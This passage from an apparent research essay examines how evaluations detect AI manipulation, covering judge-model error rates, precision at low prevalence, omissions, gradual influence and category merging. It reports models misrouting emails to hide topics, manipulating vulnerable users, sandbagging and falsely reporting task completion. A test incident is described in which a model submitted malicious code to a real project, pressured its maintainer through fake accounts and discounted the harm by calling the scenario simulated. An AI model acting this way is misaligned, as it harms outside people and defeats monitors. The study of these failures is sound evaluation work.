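There are signs of narrower tendencies. When instructions forbade letting an email's topic affect how it was sorted, only Llama 3.3 70B buried many emails, misrouting about a fifth of those it should have passed on. In the village, it kept 42% of its tokens even when its instructions prohibited manipulation. This looks like a weakness in following prohibitions, which is easier to define and test than manipulativeness.

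Zaman and colleagues also found that what made models misbehave varied by environment. Permission and incentives mattered most in bargaining and the village, while the difficulty of succeeding without manipulation mattered most in debate, sales and the committee. They explain this as a difference between misrepresenting what one will do and misrepresenting facts, although a false valuation in bargaining could arguably belong to either type. A test across all six environments gave this split only weak statistical support (*p* = 0.106). But the prediction they registered before running inbox triage was correct. Permission had about six times as much effect there as difficulty.

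A better test of a general trait would measure the same narrow behaviors in each setting. Researchers could count guilt trips, false claims and false urgency in sales, companionship and health advice. If a model's rate of guilt-tripping in one setting predicted its rate in the others, that category would generalize across settings. If its guilt-tripping also predicted its false claims, researchers would have some reason to treat manipulativeness as a general trait.

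### Manipulation that fails

One could object that predictive validity is irrelevant because manipulating someone wrongs her even if it doesn't work, just as a fraudulent letter is attempted fraud even if nobody answers it. Akbulut and colleagues, who think manipulation always involves process harm, similarly argue that developers should measure and reduce attempts whatever their effects.

Jacobs and Wallach describe predictive validity as mainly about how useful a measurement is, while the other three kinds discussed here concern what it means. Their framework therefore allows a label for guilt-tripping to be correct even when the guilt trips it identifies change nobody's mind.

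But the comparison with fraud depends on someone having tried to defraud. Suppose a companion model picked up the line "I'll wait here alone" from novels, and the woman it says this to laughs and goes to dinner. If nobody aimed the line at her and it had no effect, it is hard to say how she was wronged. She might blame the company for not training the habit out, but that is a complaint about negligence, which the transcript alone can't support. The comparison is much stronger for the experiments in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal, because the steering was deliberate.

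Jacobs and Wallach allow predictive validity to be tested against the causes of a behavior as well as its effects, so a test of these categories doesn't have to show that anyone changed their mind. In Akbulut and colleagues' synthetic policy dialogues, Gemini used manipulative cues in 1.9% of replies when its task was only to help, and in 22.3% when it had a hidden side to argue but no instructions to use cues. A valid measure of attempted manipulation should show such an increase, because the hidden side gave the model something to gain from manipulating. This is better evidence than the rate under explicit steering, where the model was told which cues to use. The annotator might still have been reacting to one-sided arguments rather than to manipulation. Researchers could check this by having a model argue openly for one side.

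A developer can claim that its new model attempts manipulation less often without evidence about whether those attempts change people's minds. It needs that evidence to claim that the model is less dangerous or to decide which tactic to train out first. In the policy studies, people changed sides almost as often when Gemini used far fewer cues.

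## What a taxonomy lets an evaluation detect

Once a team has decided which behaviors matter, a model annotator is usually better at finding them if its prompt names them. Srivastav and colleagues measured how much this helps, using their ten categories of hidden intentions. They had ChatGPT write 4,000 prompts, 400 per category, for small models they had set up to misbehave on certain topics. Half of the replies contained a hidden intention, and the researchers knew which ones. People checked about a tenth of the labels.

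### Judges told one category, ten or none

Other language models then judged the replies under three conditions. The prompt described the one category that the reply might contain, described all ten categories, or was a general question about manipulation that described no categories. Each cell below gives the false positive rate (the share of clean replies that the judge flagged), followed by the miss rate (the share of manipulative replies that it did not flag).

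| Judge | Told the category | Told all ten | Told none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.29 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.10 / 0.27 |
| o3 | 0.10 / 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.03 / 0.52 |

With all ten definitions, GPT-4.1 missed slightly less than when it was given the category, but its false alarms nearly tripled. With no definitions, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies, while Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but flagged 66% of the clean ones. In a collection where half the replies were manipulative, o3 would therefore flag about 26% of all replies and Claude Opus 4 about 82%.

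Some of the detections counted as false alarms may have been correct, since each reply had only one official label. The misses are harder to excuse because the models expressed the hidden intentions openly and within a single reply.

GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-4.1 but missed more in all three conditions. Reasoning before answering gave no consistent advantage either. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often led the model to call a manipulative reply harmless. Stronger models released since then, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, may do better.

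*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a newer paper on a related problem, tested whether five models could detect when an AI agent had falsely reported finishing a task. Each model's score was the chance that it would find a random false report more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task description, which was more than the agent had received, changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632. The models tended to treat a long series of actions as proof that the agent had finished the task. These models are no longer the strongest either, but the result suggests that a better description of what to look for doesn't always help.

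### When most flags are wrong

Half of the replies in the hidden-intentions test were manipulative, which is far more than most chatbots produce. Bayes' rule shows what happens to precision (the share of flagged replies that are really manipulative) as manipulation gets rarer. If *π* is the prevalence, *r* the share of manipulative replies that the judge catches and *f* the false positive rate, then:

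precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

The table applies this to 10,000 replies, using GPT-4.1's rates when it knew the category (*r* = 0.88, *f* = 0.10).

| Prevalence | Manipulative replies flagged | Clean replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,400 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 880 | 900 | 49% |
| 1% | 88 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 1% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. At 1% prevalence there are 99 clean replies for each manipulative one, so a judge that wrongly flags 10% of the clean replies produces about eleven false alarms for every manipulative reply it catches. For half of its flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

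Even a judge with high recall can be wrong in most of its flags when a behavior is rare. GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the replies with safetyism, the category for needless refusals and lectures. Half of the replies in that test belonged to the category, and 82% of the judge's flags were correct. With the same error rates at 5% prevalence, about 19% of its flags would be correct.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If another judge with the same error rates reread the 1,078 replies flagged at 1% prevalence, it would again flag 77 of the 88 manipulative replies and 99 of the 990 clean ones, raising precision to 44%. But two models with the same codebook often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Having a person read the 1,078 flagged replies takes longer but is safer.

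Researchers can raise precision above 8% by choosing transcripts in which manipulation is more common. De Freitas and colleagues found a manipulation rate of 37.4% when users said goodbye to companion apps, and at that rate about 84% of this judge's flags would be correct. False positive rates also depend on the text. Google DeepMind's judge, for example, must have raised fewer false alarms on ordinary replies than on its test examples.

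Srivastav and colleagues conclude that detection isn't yet reliable enough to enforce bans on manipulative AI, such as the EU's. This is convincing if enforcement means identifying individual manipulative replies. But a regulator that compares two versions of a chatbot over thousands of replies, and has people check a random sample from each, can tolerate a detector that is often wrong about individual replies.

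### Longer lists and false alarms

A team could ask the judge about each category separately, which tells it what to look for. But each question is another chance to flag a clean reply. If ten checks each have a 10% false positive rate and err independently, a clean reply has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one flag.

The extra checks catch little additional manipulation. When a reply has one hidden intention, the right check catches it 88% of the time. Running all ten checks raises the chance that at least one flags the reply to 95%, but the additional 7 points come from checks that flag it for the wrong reason. If 1% of replies are manipulative, only about 1.5% of flagged replies would be manipulative.

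Real checks don't err independently. A warm, worried sentence might wrongly trigger both "emotional manipulation" and "selective personalisation bias". If all ten checks erred on the same replies, the total would stay at 10%. GPT-4.1's 29% with all ten definitions lies between that figure and the total for independent errors, although it comes from one judgment per reply instead of ten.

Ten independent checks can each have a false positive rate of only about 1% if the overall false positive rate is to stay at 10%. A new category is therefore worth adding only if the real cases it finds justify its false alarms. If it would find 5 real cases in 10,000 replies and wrongly flag 100 others, the team might do better to have people look for that behavior where it is most likely to occur. Publishing the number of flags in each category and the number that reviewers confirmed shows which categories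 produce the most false alarms.

### Behavior that a scheme leaves out

A better judge won't find manipulation that the categories, the transcripts or the unit of labeling exclude. Two schemes with the same overall accuracy can be quite different in what they exclude.

#### Things the model doesn't mention

Suppose the woman with the companion app asks whether canceling her subscription will erase her conversations. The chatbot says yes, which is true, but doesn't mention that she can download them first. The reply contains no false statement and no phrase that an annotator could highlight. She would recognize the omission only if she knew about the download option.

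In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps across 50 benchmarks on deception. They classified each benchmark by what the model misrepresents, whom it misleads and which mechanism it uses (fabrication, omission or pragmatic distortion). Pragmatic distortion means using true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. All 50 benchmarks test fabrication, nine test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion, though none makes it the main subject. The largest group, 42%, concerns false claims about the world, as expected given how long researchers have studied hallucination.

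Evaluations test for fabrication more than for omission or distortion because fabrication is easier to check. Researchers can test for it by comparing a statement with a fact. To test for omission, they must first decide what the model should have said, and to test for distortion they must judge what a reader would infer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding two tests to every factual test, one for whether the model reports all the relevant facts and one for whether it frames them fairly.

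The survey counts benchmarks, so it shows where researchers have looked, not which behavior does the most harm. It also covers only outputs that create or maintain false beliefs, which leaves out some manipulation, such as a guilt trip, which can work on someone who believes nothing false.

Researchers can measure omission when they control the facts. In the inbox test by Zaman and colleagues, every email had a correct destination, so the researchers could tell when a model hid a topic by misrouting emails about it, even though someone reading the inbox afterwards would have noticed nothing missing. When their instructions permitted manipulation, four of the six models misrouted these emails at rates more than 25 percentage points above their ordinary error rates, while Claude Opus 4.7 almost never did.

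A longer list of categories can close part of the gap. DarkBench+, by Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026), adds four categories to the six in DarkBench. Two of them apply to all models. "Substantive evasion" means steering around a difficult question without admitting it, and "asymmetry abuse" means exploiting what a user has said she doesn't know. Across nearly 40 models, test prompts triggered evasion 37.9% of the time and asymmetry abuse 17.8%. The researchers wrote the prompts to elicit these behaviors, so the figures aren't rates for ordinary use. But DarkBench had no categories for either behavior, so a model could have evaded every hard question without being flagged.

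#### Slow influence

Suppose an AI companion tells a user once a week that her sister sounds tired of her. Each remark is mild enough to score 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. With a cutoff of 2, an evaluation would find no manipulation even if it scored all 52 remarks from a year.

Srivastav and colleagues tested single replies, and dialogues in *CogManip* last four turns, so neither could have found such a campaign. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analyzes 202 longer conversations, of 11 to 507 exchanges each, between five German speakers and four chatbots. One of its three categories, "compliance drift", covers boundaries that dissolve gradually. But each exchange has a yes-or-no label, so somebody has to decide at which exchange a gradual change became manipulation. Neighboring exchanges also resemble each other, so the 11,639 exchanges contain much less information than the same number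 of unrelated replies would.

A team could add a second round of labeling in which annotators read whole conversations and answer questions such as whether the user talks about her friends less warmly by the end and whether the chatbot encouraged the change. This takes far more reading time, and annotators may disagree about what caused the change.

#### Particular users

A model may treat most people well and manipulate a few. Srivastav and colleagues cite experiments by Williams and colleagues (2025) in which models trained on user feedback learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users while behaving normally with everyone else.

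Suppose a companion chatbot uses guilt trips in half of its replies to users who say they are lonely, and in none of its replies to anyone else. If 2% of users say they are lonely and everyone receives the same number of replies, the overall rate is 1%, which sounds low and matches no individual user's rate. A test with one cheerful simulated user who never mentions loneliness would find no guilt trips, no matter how many replies it included.

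*CogManip* gives each simulated user a profile that includes psychological vulnerabilities. This makes the behavior more likely to appear, but researchers also need a comparison to show that the model is targeting vulnerable people. They could send the same request from two profiles that differ only in whether the user has mentioned being lonely, then label the replies without knowing which profile each one went to.

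#### Other languages

DarkBench+ contains 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. On average, the models showed dark patterns in 28.2% of replies in Chinese and 28.9% in English, but individual models differed more between languages, and in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4, with reasoning on, scored 17.9% in Chinese and 11.7% in English, while Gemma 3 27B scored 37.1% in Chinese and 43.6% in English. Liu, Jing and colleagues describe Claude models as consistent across the two languages, but Claude Opus 4's scores differ by 6.2 percentage points.

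The differences may come partly from the judges. Three language models voted on each reply, with instructions in the same language as the reply, so a judge that is stricter in English would make every chatbot look worse in English.

Translating prompts also leaves the list of tactics unchanged. Liu, Jing and colleagues wrote theirs in Chinese and had GPT-4o translate them. A German-speaking chatbot could move from the formal "Sie" to the intimate "du" just before asking a favor, and a codebook written for English would have no entry for this. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may not cover culturally specific forms of influence.

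### The software maintainer

In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, produced a case that doesn't fit most taxonomies. These taxonomies assume that a chatbot manipulates the person it is talking to.

According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into approving the code. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

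Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

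Several taxonomies have a category for the tactic. Fake supporters create a false impression of agreement, which resembles "simulated consensus signalling" in Srivastav and colleagues' list and "social conformity pressure" in Akbulut and colleagues'. But Srivastav and colleagues limit hidden intentions to influence on users, and Akbulut and colleagues label replies to the person in the conversation. Shi, Zhang and colleagues do record whom a model deceives, but the maintainer fits none of their three audiences, which are users, evaluators, and developers (the people and processes that train the model).

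A second problem is deciding which text to label. An annotator who read only what the model told its testers could miss the fake accounts, because the model applied the pressure in messages to someone else. An evaluation of agents therefore has to label every message or post the model sends, whoever receives it. The codebook can record the target (user, evaluator, another person) separately from the tactic, so it doesn't need a separate version of each category for each kind of target.

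#### What the model took the maintainer to be

In its first report, in August, UK AISI couldn't say to what extent the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet when it resumed the task instead of answering questions, it continued the attack in every sample they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

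The model often justified its behavior by reasoning that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds the researchers judged invalid. If a codebook counted pressure as manipulation only when the model believed its target was real, an annotator who read this reasoning might not label the fake accounts as manipulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. They also warn that such reasoning can mislead automated monitors. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behavior because the model's faulty reasoning seemed to justify it.

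One case can show that a scheme has a gap, but not how often models' behavior falls into it. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, but there they measured the attack as a whole, which a model can carry out without pressuring anyone.

### How merging and weighting change a ranking

Even when an evaluation detects every behavior on its list, the way it combines the categories can determine which model looks worse. Suppose annotators read 100 replies from each of two models. All six of model B's guilt trips also contain false urgency, while model A never uses both in the same reply.

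| | Model A | Model B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 9 | 3 | A |
| Guilt-tripping | 2 | 6 | B |
| False urgency | 2 | 6 | B |
| Average of the three categories | 4.3 | 5.0 | B |
| Guilt-tripping and urgency merged as "pressure" | 4 | 6 | B |
| Average of flattery and pressure | 6.5 | 4.5 | A |
| The same, with pressure counting four times | 5.0 | 5.4 | B |

Merging the two categories changes the ranking because flattery now makes up half of the average instead of a third, and model B's replies that use both merged tactics count once instead of twice. Weighting pressure more heavily restores the original ranking. The replies are the same throughout, so a company that chose the formula after seeing the results could make either model look better.

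The published benchmark *CogManip* scores each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies and adds the scores, so a point for one strategy counts as much as a point for any other. By this total, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 were the most manipulative of 13 models, each averaging more than 30 points out of 150.

Sycophantic feedback, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging (roughly, feigning weakness or holding back ability) contributed the most points, but they weren't the strategies most closely associated with the simulated user giving in. Each extra point of faked authority was associated with a drop of 0.126 in the user's resistance, on a scale from 0 to 1. An extra point of tactical deception was associated with a drop of only 0.010, and an extra point of strategic sandbagging with a rise of 0.026.

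Weights based on these slopes would rank the models differently, but the slopes are a poor basis for weights. They are correlations across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. GPT-4o played every user, and another version of GPT-4o judged the dialogues. A team with better evidence about harm could use it to set weights. Otherwise, it is better to publish the 15 scores without a total.

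Merging categories can also make a behavior count as acceptable. Bian and colleagues merge the six categories for their film and Werewolf clips into two groups, consistent and inconsistent with truthful communication. Selective withholding goes in the first group, along with full disclosure, because a person can withhold something without saying anything false. Selective withholding accounts for 22% of the "consistent" film clips and 65% of the "consistent" Werewolf clips. Bian and colleagues say that the group label doesn't mean a reply is complete or free of misleading content, but anyone who used only the two groups would count most of this concealment as a kind of honesty.

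### Looking for what the list misses

The simplest remedy is to add an "other manipulation" category and have people review the replies placed in it. A model annotator using this category has roughly the same task as Srivastav and colleagues' judges had when they were given no definitions. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies contain manipulation that the list doesn't cover. At GPT-4.1's rates without definitions, the judge would flag about 80 of those 100 replies and 1,881 clean ones. Only 4% of its flags would be right, so they couldn't be used to estimate how often such manipulation occurs. But a person who read 200 of the flagged replies would find about eight real cases, which might suggest a new category.

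The method depends heavily on the judge. Without definitions, o3 would have flagged 48 of the 100 replies and 297 clean ones. That leaves less to read, but every example of a subtle tactic might be among the 52 it missed. An "other" category also does little to catch omissions or slow influence, because nothing in a single reply looks wrong.

To find behaviors that the taxonomy doesn't list, people have to read transcripts that the judge did not flag and code them openly, without consulting the taxonomy. Reading 500 random unflagged replies would almost certainly reveal an unlisted behavior that occurs in 1% of them, but would have only about a 5% chance of revealing one that occurs in 1 in 10,000.

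Readers are more likely to find gaps in the taxonomy if they read whole conversations instead of single replies and sample separately from each language, from users who have said they are in distress, and from agents' messages to outsiders. To spot omissions, they also need to see what the model knew, such as the product description or the contents of the inbox. The team should repeat this reading whenever a new model comes out, because the gaps may be different.

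A category with a count of zero is also worth checking. Two of the strategies in *CogManip*, "doubling down" and "fact denial", never appeared in 13,000 dialogues. The paper suggests that safety training has suppressed them, which is plausible. But a model can double down only after someone has objected, and a four-turn dialogue leaves little room for that. The judge might also fail to recognize these strategies, which researchers could test by mixing examples written for the purpose into the real dialogues.

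Held-out categories test whether an evaluation can detect manipulation that its designers didn't list. A team gives the judge nine of its ten definitions and an "other" option, then checks how many examples of the tenth behavior the judge flags. Repeating this for each category gives ten estimates of how well the judge detects manipulation it has no definition for. Srivastav and colleagues' condition without definitions is a harsher version of this test, since it withholds all ten at once.

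Simpler classifiers were also trained on examples of each hidden intention. When the same intention appeared with a new topic, the F1 score fell below 0.15 for several categories. The classifiers had learned the topics instead of the behavior, which a test on familiar topics would not have revealed.

A team can also hold out a whole setting, as Zaman and colleagues did with inbox triage. For example, it could write a taxonomy of tactics from companion app transcripts, then check how much of the manipulation by shopping assistants it covers.

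Testing on held-out categories probably makes an evaluation look better than it is. A held-out tenth category comes from the same authors as the other nine, and language models' training data includes a great deal about guilt trips and false urgency, so withholding a definition from the prompt doesn't make the tactic unfamiliar. For a harder test, a judge given only DarkBench's original six categories could label the replies that DarkBench+ classifies as substantive evasion or asymmetry abuse. The share it flagged as "other" would estimate how much of this behavior a team using the older list could have noticed before someone extended it.
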